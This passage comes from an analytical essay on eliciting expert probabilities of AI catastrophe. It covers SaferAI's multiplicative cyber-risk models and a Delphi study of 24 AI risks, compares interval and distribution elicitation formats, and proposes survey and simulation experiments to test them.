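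If Bouchard is right that the slow scenario pulled forecasts upwards, it pulled them in the right direction for mathematics and programming, where most forecasters expected too little progress. That would be luck, and it wouldn't justify the design, because the same scenario would have made forecasts worse if AI progress had stalled.

The Riemann proof has made some people more worried about catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who says that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should work for anything people can reliably test, including making AI better at building AI. Another expert might agree and expect faster cures for disease. Both would now predict more votes for the rapid scenario, but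 only Yudkowsky would raise his estimate of the risk of extinction.

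## Low, best and high estimates in AI risk models and Delphi studies

Quantitative risk models set out how AI progress might end in a catastrophe, whereas LEAP leaves each expert to work this out privately. The modeller splits the path to a harm into steps, asks experts for a low, a best and a high value for each step, and combines the answers. The nuclear industry has long assessed its risks with similar methods, but hardly anyone had applied them to AI before 2025.

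### From attackers to dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present one of the first systematic attempts. The lead author works at SaferAI, an AI risk research organization. The team modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and each model multiplies the same four factors:

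$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. These steps include getting into a network, running malicious code there and gaining administrator rights.

To find out what AI adds to the risk, the researchers describe a hacking task and ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. The experts then estimate each factor for attackers who have that system. The researchers repeat this for five tasks of increasing difficulty to see how risk grows with AI's abilities. In the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, which has ten factors, each expert made 50 estimates and revised them after a discussion.

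In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each estimate consists of four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the range contains the true value. The analyst learns from the last answer whether the expert means a 60% range or a 90% one, though overprecision can still make the range too narrow.

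The questions don't define "best guess". The analysts treat it as the mode, and Murray and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to report their most likely value. The analysts then fit a beta curve to each probability and a PERT curve to each quantity, such as the number of attackers. They adjust the PERT limits to match the expert's range.

Other AI risk models use different inputs. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into broad bands that together span orders of magnitude. Rodriguez and colleagues measure how much AI reduces the cost of the hardest steps in a cyberattack. Righetti starts from a hypothetical test result, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by terrorists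 would become.

### One ninetieth of the harm

Multiplying the best guesses is a shortcut that can produce large errors. Suppose a simpler model has three independent factors, and the belief about each is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.

| | Most likely value | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 37 | 100 | 165 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.37% | 1% | 1.65% |
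| Damage per success | $370,000 | $1 million | $1.65 million |
| Product: yearly harm | $50,000 | $1 million | $4.5 million |

The mean harm is $4.5 million a year. Multiplying the three most likely values gives about one ninetieth of that, and multiplying the medians gives about two ninths. For $n$ independent factors with log standard deviation $\sigma$, the shares are

$$\frac{\text{product of modes}}{\text{mean harm}} = e^{-3n\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \frac{\text{product of medians}}{\text{mean harm}} = e^{-n\sigma^2/2}.$$

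A model with many factors can therefore give a wrong estimate even if the experts are fairly sure of each factor. With ten factors, each with a log standard deviation of only 0.5, the product of the modes is about 1/43 of the mean.

The error goes the other way for steps that usually succeed, because their probabilities have a long tail towards zero. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an expert's belief about each step's success rate follows a beta distribution with a mode of 87.5% and a mean of 80%. Multiplying the modes gives a 26% chance that the attack succeeds, but multiplying the means gives only 11%. SaferAI's ransomware model has steps like this, such as an intruder collecting confidential files, which has a baseline estimate of 90% and a range of 75% to 95%. So using "most likely" answers throughout a model can overstate an attack's chance of success while understating the number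 of attackers and the damage.

### What a simulation keeps

Murray and colleagues call combining modes directly "statistically unsound" and run a simulation instead. It draws one value from each fitted curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. In the three-factor example, the results would average $4.5 million. Multiplying the three means gives the same answer when the factors are independent, but the simulation also shows the spread, including a 9% chance that yearly harm exceeds $10 million.

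The bounded PERT curve causes less error here than it did with absolute limits. Fitted to the mode and the true 5th and 95th percentiles of the damage per attack, it has a mean of about $2 million, not far from the correct $1.65 million. It still rules out damage above roughly $11 million, although the expert gives such damage a chance of almost 1%.

Ranges that are too narrow cause a much larger error. If the experts give the right most likely values but the log standard deviations are half as large as they should be, the simulated harm is about $150,000 a year instead of $4.5 million, or one twenty-ninth of the right answer, even though the simulation runs correctly.

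Something similar seems to have happened in some of the cyber models. Human experts provided estimates only for the small-business ransomware model. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists. With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk rose above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios but fell below it for espionage by top-level state hackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the mean. In the three-factor example, halving a factor's log standard deviation without changing its best guess cuts its mean by two thirds. Part of the fall may reflect a real judgement, since the simulated experts also argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

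In the small-business model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of total risk also had a much heavier tail. Their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, which for a lognormal curve requires a log standard deviation above 1.35. A reader who saw only that middle half would underestimate the average harm.

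The nine human experts differed in how they used ranges. If experts treated disagreement as a reason for doubt, each would give wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. The width of a range therefore seems to depend partly on personal habit, which then affects the size of the tail in the simulation.

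Showing experts a number before asking for their own may also bias their estimates. For the baseline, the researchers wrote estimates first and had a specialist review them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which they secretly altered three of twelve probabilities. When they raised one from 50% to 85%, the reviewer objected and suggested 60%. He also questioned the other two. This is encouraging, but he was the only reviewer and knew that some values might be false. His 60% may have been his own view, or the 85% may have pulled his estimate upwards.

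### Average damage and rare disasters

The ranges in these models express uncertainty about an average, such as the average damage per attack, not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is $1.1 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $100,000. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they probably underestimate risks with heavy tails, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

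An average can be correct without showing how likely a catastrophe is. A certain loss of $10 billion every year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss. Their models estimate expected economic damage, not the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They hope to extend the method to biological weapons and loss of control, where rare disasters matter most.

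### When factors rise together

The factors in the three-factor example were assumed to be independent, but real factors are often correlated. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, for example, more people will attempt them. The table shows the results when every pair of factors has the same correlation on the logarithmic scale.

| Correlation | Mean yearly harm | Product of modes as a share of the mean |
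|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | $2.1 million | 1/42 |
| 0 | $4.5 million | 1/90 |
| 0.5 | $20 million | 1/400 |
| 1 | $90 million | 1/1,800 |

A positive correlation between the factors raises the mean because their worst values tend to occur together. The modes and medians of the individual factors don't change, so multiplying best guesses gives the same answer whatever the correlation. A negative correlation lowers the mean. This could happen if the targets with the most to lose also have the best defences.

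SaferAI's models include some of the links between factors. Experts estimate each step of an attack assuming the previous one succeeded, and all the factors for the same level of AI ability. But the models leave out the correlation between the chance of success and the number of attackers, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges as a simplification. That correlation is probably positive, so leaving it out probably makes the estimated harm too low.

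### What 272 experts meant by a catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts who considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

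For the severity question, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years for each risk, instead of giving low, best and high values. The study defined each level for ten kinds of harm, two of which appear in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
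| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion |

A harm could also be catastrophic without deaths or financial losses, for example through a worldwide collapse of democracy or loss of privacy.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level within five years if organizations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts, the average was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

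These figures are far higher than the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030. But LEAP's catastrophe has to kill more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study's top level doesn't require any deaths. Damage of $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion in five years, and one expert wrote that even pragmatic measures against discrimination by AI "will struggle to keep it under $20 billion annually". On that view, many biased decisions about jobs, loans and insurance could together count as a catastrophe without anything resembling a disaster.

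The scale's two thresholds also equate one death with $100,000. The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expects a loss of $50 billion has to round it up to catastrophic or down to severe. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already do more damage than that each year.

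The count of 18 is also uncertain. The average for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different sample of experts could have put it below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and say small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it.

These answers aren't enough to calculate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks would cause a catastrophe. If each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. The categories also overlap, since a bioweapon designed with AI's help fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 would cause a catastrophe, which would have been the most useful number for comparison with other surveys.

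### Five levels and an equal share of 20%

Partition dependence could have affected these answers, because an equal split gives each of the five levels 20%. Under the mixing formula, if equal shares have a weight of one quarter, an expert who believes a catastrophe is impossible will report 5%, and one who believes it has a 6.7% chance will report 10%. A moderate bias toward equal shares could therefore keep all 24 risks at or above 5%, even if the experts thought some of them almost harmless.

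The highest figures are harder to explain this way. An average of 21.5% is already above an equal share, so a pull towards 20% would have lowered it slightly. Under the formula, equal shares also cannot have a weight above 35%, because the average for competition between AI developers or states fell to 7% with pragmatic measures.

An equal share may be more than 20%. The bottom two levels cover total losses below $1 million over five years, and losses from fraud alone surely exceed that. An expert who rules out those levels and divides the probability equally among the other three would give each 33%. But at least some experts did not spread their probabilities evenly. One put 70% on substantial harm from discrimination, 30% on severe harm and nothing on the top level.

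The repeated rounds may not have removed any partition dependence. Experts saw a chart of the group's answers, and the form already showed their own earlier answers. If most of them had started too close to 20%, the chart would have made those answers look normal. The researchers could test for partition dependence by splitting the top level at 100 million deaths for half of the experts and comparing the two groups' totals.

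### Keeping or dropping the worried minority

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the Delphi study, says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Its charts show that these figures are averages of the experts' answers. An average may differ from the typical expert's answer, especially here, because Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes.

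Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and each says either 2% or 50%.

| Experts who say 50% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 of 10 | 2% | 11.6% |
| 4 of 10 | 2% | 21.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 50% | 30.8% |

The median reflects only the majority's estimate, so it jumps when the worried experts become the majority, whereas the mean changes steadily with each expert who changes sides. As with the forecasts of dates, a government that trusts the experts equally should plan with the mean. If it plans for 2% when two of the ten say 50%, it is assuming that those two are certainly wrong.

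The case for the median is that some extreme answers are mistakes. One of the two experts who said 50% might have misread the question or counted $20 billion a year of ordinary losses as a catastrophe. A single such answer adds almost five percentage points to the mean but does not change the median. Who took part could also skew the mean. The Delphi study recruited partly through referrals and a public form on which experts could nominate themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations it tracked completed the survey. If worried experts were more willing to take part, the mean would overstate the wider field's concern, and the median would usually be affected less.

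When a question has several levels, the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. If three experts are each certain of a different level, the median for every level is zero. The means still add up to 100%, which is a good reason for the Delphi study to report them. But publishing the share of experts who gave the top level more than, say, 25% would have shown how much of each average came from a minority.

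Risk modelers also have to decide when to pool experts' estimates. Suppose three experts estimate three factors, and each thinks a different factor is 10 while the other two are 1.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Expert B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Expert C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Median of each factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of each factor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

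In this example, all three experts agree that the harm is 10, but pooling their estimates of each factor first gives either 1 or 64. SaferAI's researchers use medians only to start the experts' discussion, so that outliers don't dominate it. For the final result, each run of the simulation takes all its factors from one randomly chosen expert. This gives the correct answer of 10 and keeps the minority's estimates in the total.

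## Formats that ask about the tail directly

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the kind of four-step question that SaferAI later used. In a three-point question, the researcher sets a confidence level, such as 80%, and the expert gives a range to match it. In the four-step version, the expert chooses the range first and then rates their confidence in it.

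The researchers ran three small studies. In two, epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is too low but much better than most earlier research found. The advantage over three-point questions was 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so it could be large or close to zero.

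To compare ranges that experts hold with different confidence, an analyst has to stretch or shrink them. A common rule scales each side of the range in proportion to the confidence level, so turning a 60% range into a 90% range makes each side half as long again. The rule works badly for lopsided beliefs. The expert whose belief about catastrophe is lognormal, with a median of 1%, would give a 60% range of 0.28% to 3.5%. This expert's actual 90% range is 0.08% to 11.8%, but the rule gives −0.08% to 4.8%, so the lower end is impossible and the upper end is less than half the correct value.

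The fourth answer is also hard to interpret when the quantity is the chance of a single event. An epidemiologist can check a range for next year's cases by counting them, but nobody will ever observe whether the chance of an AI catastrophe was 2% or 20%, so researchers can't score an expert who is 90% sure that it lies between those figures.

Many protocols ask for the low and high values before the best guess, in the hope that people will consider more possibilities. Three online experiments published in 2020 tested this with questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Giving the range first made best guesses significantly more accurate in only one experiment, and only for one of three kinds of question. Pooling the experiments shows a small advantage for giving the range first. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on how often they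 contained the truth. The experiments also didn't reproduce Block and Harper's finding that people give better ranges after writing down a best guess, so the order of three-point questions probably matters little.

### Filling in the whole range

*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a method that makes people consider every possible outcome. The form divides the whole range into intervals, and people give each one a probability until the total is 100%. The analyst then builds a 90% range by starting with the most probable interval and adding its neighbours. The paper introduces the method with the example of an online calculator that the mortgage company Freddie Mac had until December 2010. The calculator asked house buyers how much their home would gain in value each year and rejected any number below zero, although average American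 house prices had recently fallen by as much as 12% in a year.

| Quantity | People | Hits when people state a 90% range | Hits when the analyst builds it from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which American presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The new ranges were wider but no better centred. For the presidents, they spanned 36 years instead of 18. The number of intervals on the form also affected the answers. In the Washington experiment, people with 20 intervals gave some probability to about six of them, while people with 10 gave some to about four, but the ranges were still narrower with 20 intervals.

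Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that some of the extra width was an artefact, because people may put probability on outcomes they consider impossible when a form seems to call for it. In ten experiments, they asked participants for best guesses about sports results or other people's preferences. Some participants also filled in a whole distribution, and the researchers measured everyone's confidence in their best guess in the same way. Filling in the distribution usually raised confidence slightly, whereas it should have lowered confidence if it had made people take other outcomes more seriously.

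In two of the experiments, both about basketball scores, some people first marked the ranges of scores they thought possible and then filled in the distribution. More than 60% of them gave some probability to a range they hadn't marked. In most of the experiments that allowed the comparison, Hu and Simmons also found the wider ranges that Haran and colleagues had reported. So people can give a little probability to extreme outcomes while becoming more confident about the middle of the range.

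Probability given to outcomes that respondents had ruled out would matter a great deal in a question about extinction. A respondent who thinks extinction is impossible, but puts 1% in the last box because leaving it empty looks wrong, reports the same risk as someone who believes the risk is 1%. The 1% could also be a sincere second thought, since people don't think of everything when they first mark what is possible. A survey could ask anyone who gives probability to an outcome they had ruled out whether they now believe it could happen.

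Neither team tested expert judgments of single events, the situation that matters most here. Haran and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tried the method on such events (for example, whether an earthquake will hit a building), and Hu and Simmons had no expert participants.

### Percentiles or boxes

Researchers can also get a distribution by asking for percentiles. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares this approach with asking for probabilities, using 1,147 people and 36 forecasting questions. Participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of a quantity, and also divided 100% among five ranges of values. Percentile answers distinguished good forecasters from bad ones more reliably and with fewer questions, but people made more mistakes with percentiles and more often seemed confused.

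Reliability of this kind doesn't help with a rare catastrophe. Suppose a researcher asks for those five percentiles of the share of humanity that AI will kill this century. Ana, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, truthfully answers zero five times, as does somebody who puts it at one in a million. Somebody who puts it at 6% gives four zeros and then 100%. Ben, at 40%, gives three zeros and then 100% twice. The median answer to Grace and colleagues' extinction question was 5%, so about half of the AI researchers could appear to see no risk if asked for these percentiles.

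Adding a 99th or 99.9th percentile would help in theory, but people are bad at judging such extreme values, as Alpert and Raiffa found with their students. Ana can enter her 1% directly in a box labelled "extinction", though she may then shift her answer towards giving every box the same probability.

### Drawing a distribution after seeing an anchor

Asking for a whole distribution seems to help when someone has just seen a misleading number. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 Americans about the price of a hotel room in Rome. Most first said whether the average price was above or below an anchor of $134 or $546. Some then stated the average, while others drew a histogram of all the prices.

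The higher anchor raised the directly stated average by $189, from $292 to $481. It raised the average of the histograms by about $80, from $339 to $418. The effect on the directly stated average was 2.4 times as large.

Part of this improvement may come from the form. Its sixteen boxes ran from $0 to $799, so a flat histogram would average $400, and a tendency to give each box an equal share would move everyone's average towards that figure, whatever anchor they had seen. People who saw no anchor drew histograms that averaged $363, although the true average was about $280. But this tendency can't easily explain the whole improvement, because a flat histogram has a standard deviation of $231 and the ones people drew were much narrower, at about $140.

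Both anchors also made the histograms narrower than those of people who had seen no anchor. An AI researcher who has just read that colleagues gave a 5% chance of extinction might therefore move towards that figure and also become more confident in it. A histogram doesn't help if the question is only whether extinction will happen, because it would have just two bars, and drawing them would be the same as stating the probability. But the benefit Holm and colleagues found could carry over to quantities such as the number of deaths.

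### Second thoughts and bets

Analysts sometimes challenge people's first answers. In *Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) tried two such challenges on 110 students in Turin, who estimated quantities such as the area of Italy. Some students had to consider whether anything could explain a true value outside their range. Others imagined a bet in which they would lose €100 if the true value was beyond one end of their range and win €1 otherwise. A person should accept that bet only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 101.

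The students changed only about a third of their answers after either challenge. About half of the true values fell outside their 90% ranges, when only a tenth should have. Thinking of explanations led to more revisions than betting did, but it didn't significantly reduce how often the true value fell outside the range.

The researchers also had half of the students name a value for each stated probability, and the other half give probabilities for set values. Earlier studies had found that set values worked much better, but here they helped only slightly. Ferretti and colleagues suggest that this was because the set values lay between limits the students had chosen themselves, which were already too narrow. A question about the share of humanity killed by AI avoids this problem because its limits are always 0% and 100%.

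Bets were more useful for checking the middle of a distribution. People should be equally happy to bet on either side of their own median, but in about half of the cases the students preferred one side. Among students who had stated the median themselves, 59% of the resulting revisions moved it towards the truth and 32% moved it away. Among those who had given probabilities for set values, the revisions were as likely to move the median away from the truth as towards it.

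A bet can't measure how likely someone thinks extinction is. Nobody who bet on extinction could collect, so even Ben should bet against it. An interviewer can ask for a comparison instead, such as whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing the single red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If Ana and Ben both say "more likely" or "about the same", the interviewer tries an urn with fewer balls.

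*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool based on such choices. People never state a value, and the program builds a range from the values their choices don't rule out. In four experiments, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight direct methods, and its best guesses were more accurate. A version for AI catastrophe would need a different first urn for each respondent, because people shown an urn of a million balls could think the researcher expects a tiny answer. The list of rare events in the "1 in X" experiment may have had the same effect.

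### One AI question, rewritten

A version of Grace and colleagues' extinction question that used the better parts of these formats could have five steps.

1. **Definition.** An AI catastrophe means that, by the end of 2100, AI has caused human extinction, a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, or the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If more than one applies, count only the first on this list.
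2. **Probability.** How likely is an AI catastrophe? Use as many decimal places as you need.
3. **Kinds of catastrophe.** Suppose one happens. Divide 100% among the three kinds.
4. **Other futures.** Suppose none happens. Divide 100% among the remaining outcomes, from "much worse than today" to "much better".
5. **Check.** Here are the overall probabilities that your answers imply. Would you change any of them?

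If Ana answers 1% in step 2 and assigns all of it to extinction in step 3, her estimate for extinction stays at 1% whatever she says about the other futures, because the analyst fits a curve only to the answers in step 4. A reader can also separate extinction from disempowerment, which the original wording doesn't allow.

But step 2 is still a yes-or-no question, and under the mixing formula such questions inflate small probabilities the most. To measure this inflation, the survey could show each respondent a list of possible futures before step 2. Every list would include catastrophe and either one, four or nine other futures.

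Suppose the average answer is 8% from people with two futures on their list and 5% from people with five. The equal share fell from 50% to 20%, and the answers fell by 3 points, so the weight on equal shares is 3/30, or 10%. The underlying belief is then

$$p = \frac{8\% - 0.1 \times 50\%}{0.9} \approx 3.3\%.$$

The third group tests the formula, which predicts an average of 4% for a list of ten. If that group's average is 2% or 7%, the formula is wrong and the analyst shouldn't use it to correct anything. The analyst should instead publish the three averages separately, which would at least show how much the list affects the answers.

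Respondents may still disagree about what counts as caused by AI, so the survey could give a few borderline cases, such as a war in which AI chose the targets, and state whether each one counts.

### The missing experiment

A randomized test of the three-case format could ask four groups about the same outcome, that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The table shows the probability an analyst would calculate if Ana and Ben answered honestly in each format.

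| Format | What people give | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point | Lowest, highest and most likely share of humanity killed, with a PERT curve | 59% | 59% |
| Scenario | Probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and of the outcome in each | 1% | 40% |
| Direct | Probability of the outcome | 1% | 40% |
| Full distribution | Probabilities for every range of deaths, from none to everyone | 1% | 40% |

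The 59% comes entirely from the curve. Both people answer 0%, 100% and 0%, and the PERT curve for those answers puts $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of its probability above 10%. An experiment that compared only the calculated tails would therefore show a very large effect even if the format did not change anyone's beliefs.

To separate the two effects, the researchers should also ask the other three groups the direct question, on a new page after the first format. If the three-point group then gives a median of 8% and the group that answered only the direct question gives 5%, thinking about a worst case would have raised the estimate, and the gap between 8% and the fitted figure would come from the analyst's fitting. A median of 3% would suggest that naming a most likely case had made people think less about the danger. Some people will try to match their earlier answers, so the new page shouldn't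 display those answers.

If answers vary as much as they did in Grace and colleagues' survey, the study would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a format that doubles the estimated odds of catastrophe. With four groups, that is 760 people, fewer than answered the general extinction question in 2023. Detecting a format that raises the estimated odds by a fifth would take about 2,800 people per group. Researchers should also run the experiment on the public, but analyse those results separately, because people who have never thought about the subject may be easier to sway.

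### Simulated worlds with known odds

Such an experiment could show that two formats give different answers, but not which answer is right. Most of the tests described so far used temperatures, hotel prices or general knowledge, where researchers could look up the right answers. Those tests show which formats suit ordinary quantities, but a format that correctly widens people's temperature ranges could still lead them to exaggerate the probability of a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

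Simulations can supply rare events whose true odds researchers know. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) use them to test 24 AI language models. They run a computer-generated world to a certain point, write a report on its state and history, and ask the models what will happen next. They then replay the world 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. If a disaster happens in 15 of the replays, its chance was about 1.5%.

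This largely avoids the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described with scoring forecasts of rare events. The real world shows each outcome once, but here a researcher can compare a forecast $f$ with the true chance $q$ itself. For rare events, Lee and colleagues measure the error in bits:

$$q \log_2 \frac{q}{f} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-f}.$$

If the true chance is 1.5%, the penalty is 0.025 bits for an answer of 5%, 0.039 bits for 0.1% and 0.42 bits for 30%. An answer 15 times too low is slightly worse than one about three times too high, and both are far better than 30%.

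One of the worlds is an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. For events with a true chance of 5% or less, the true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. The size of the error also depended on how the researchers asked the question.

In a strategy game based on Civilization, the models gave rare events an average chance of 13% to 34% when the truth was about 2%. They made what looks like the opposite mistake with quantities, setting the upper percentiles too low. At the longest horizon, the outcome exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have done so 25% of the time. They also set the upper percentiles too low for historical measles cases in the United States. A yes-or-no question and a percentile question could therefore give opposite impressions of how well the same forecaster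 handles extremes.

Both results can be partly explained without assuming a bias in how the models judge extremes. The researchers selected the rare events for their low true chances, which any forecaster with incomplete information would tend to overestimate. The models saw only a written report, while the replays started from the complete state of the world. And most quantities in the strategy game grow quickly after the point where the report ends, so the models may have set the whole range too low rather than too narrow.

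These problems matter less in a comparison of formats, because researchers would test every format on the same events and the same report. They could ask about one simulated disaster with three-point, scenario, direct and full-distribution questions, and see which answers came closest to the known odds. They should test people as well as language models, since a format may mislead only one of them.

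A thousand replays are too few for very rare events. Measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take a million. Each replay simulates ten years of the city in about a tenth of a second, so a million would take roughly 31 hours on one processor core. The reports also list every disaster the city has already had, which gives forecasters a record that doesn't exist for AI catastrophe. To make the test more like the real question, researchers could ask only about kinds of disaster that have never happened in that city.
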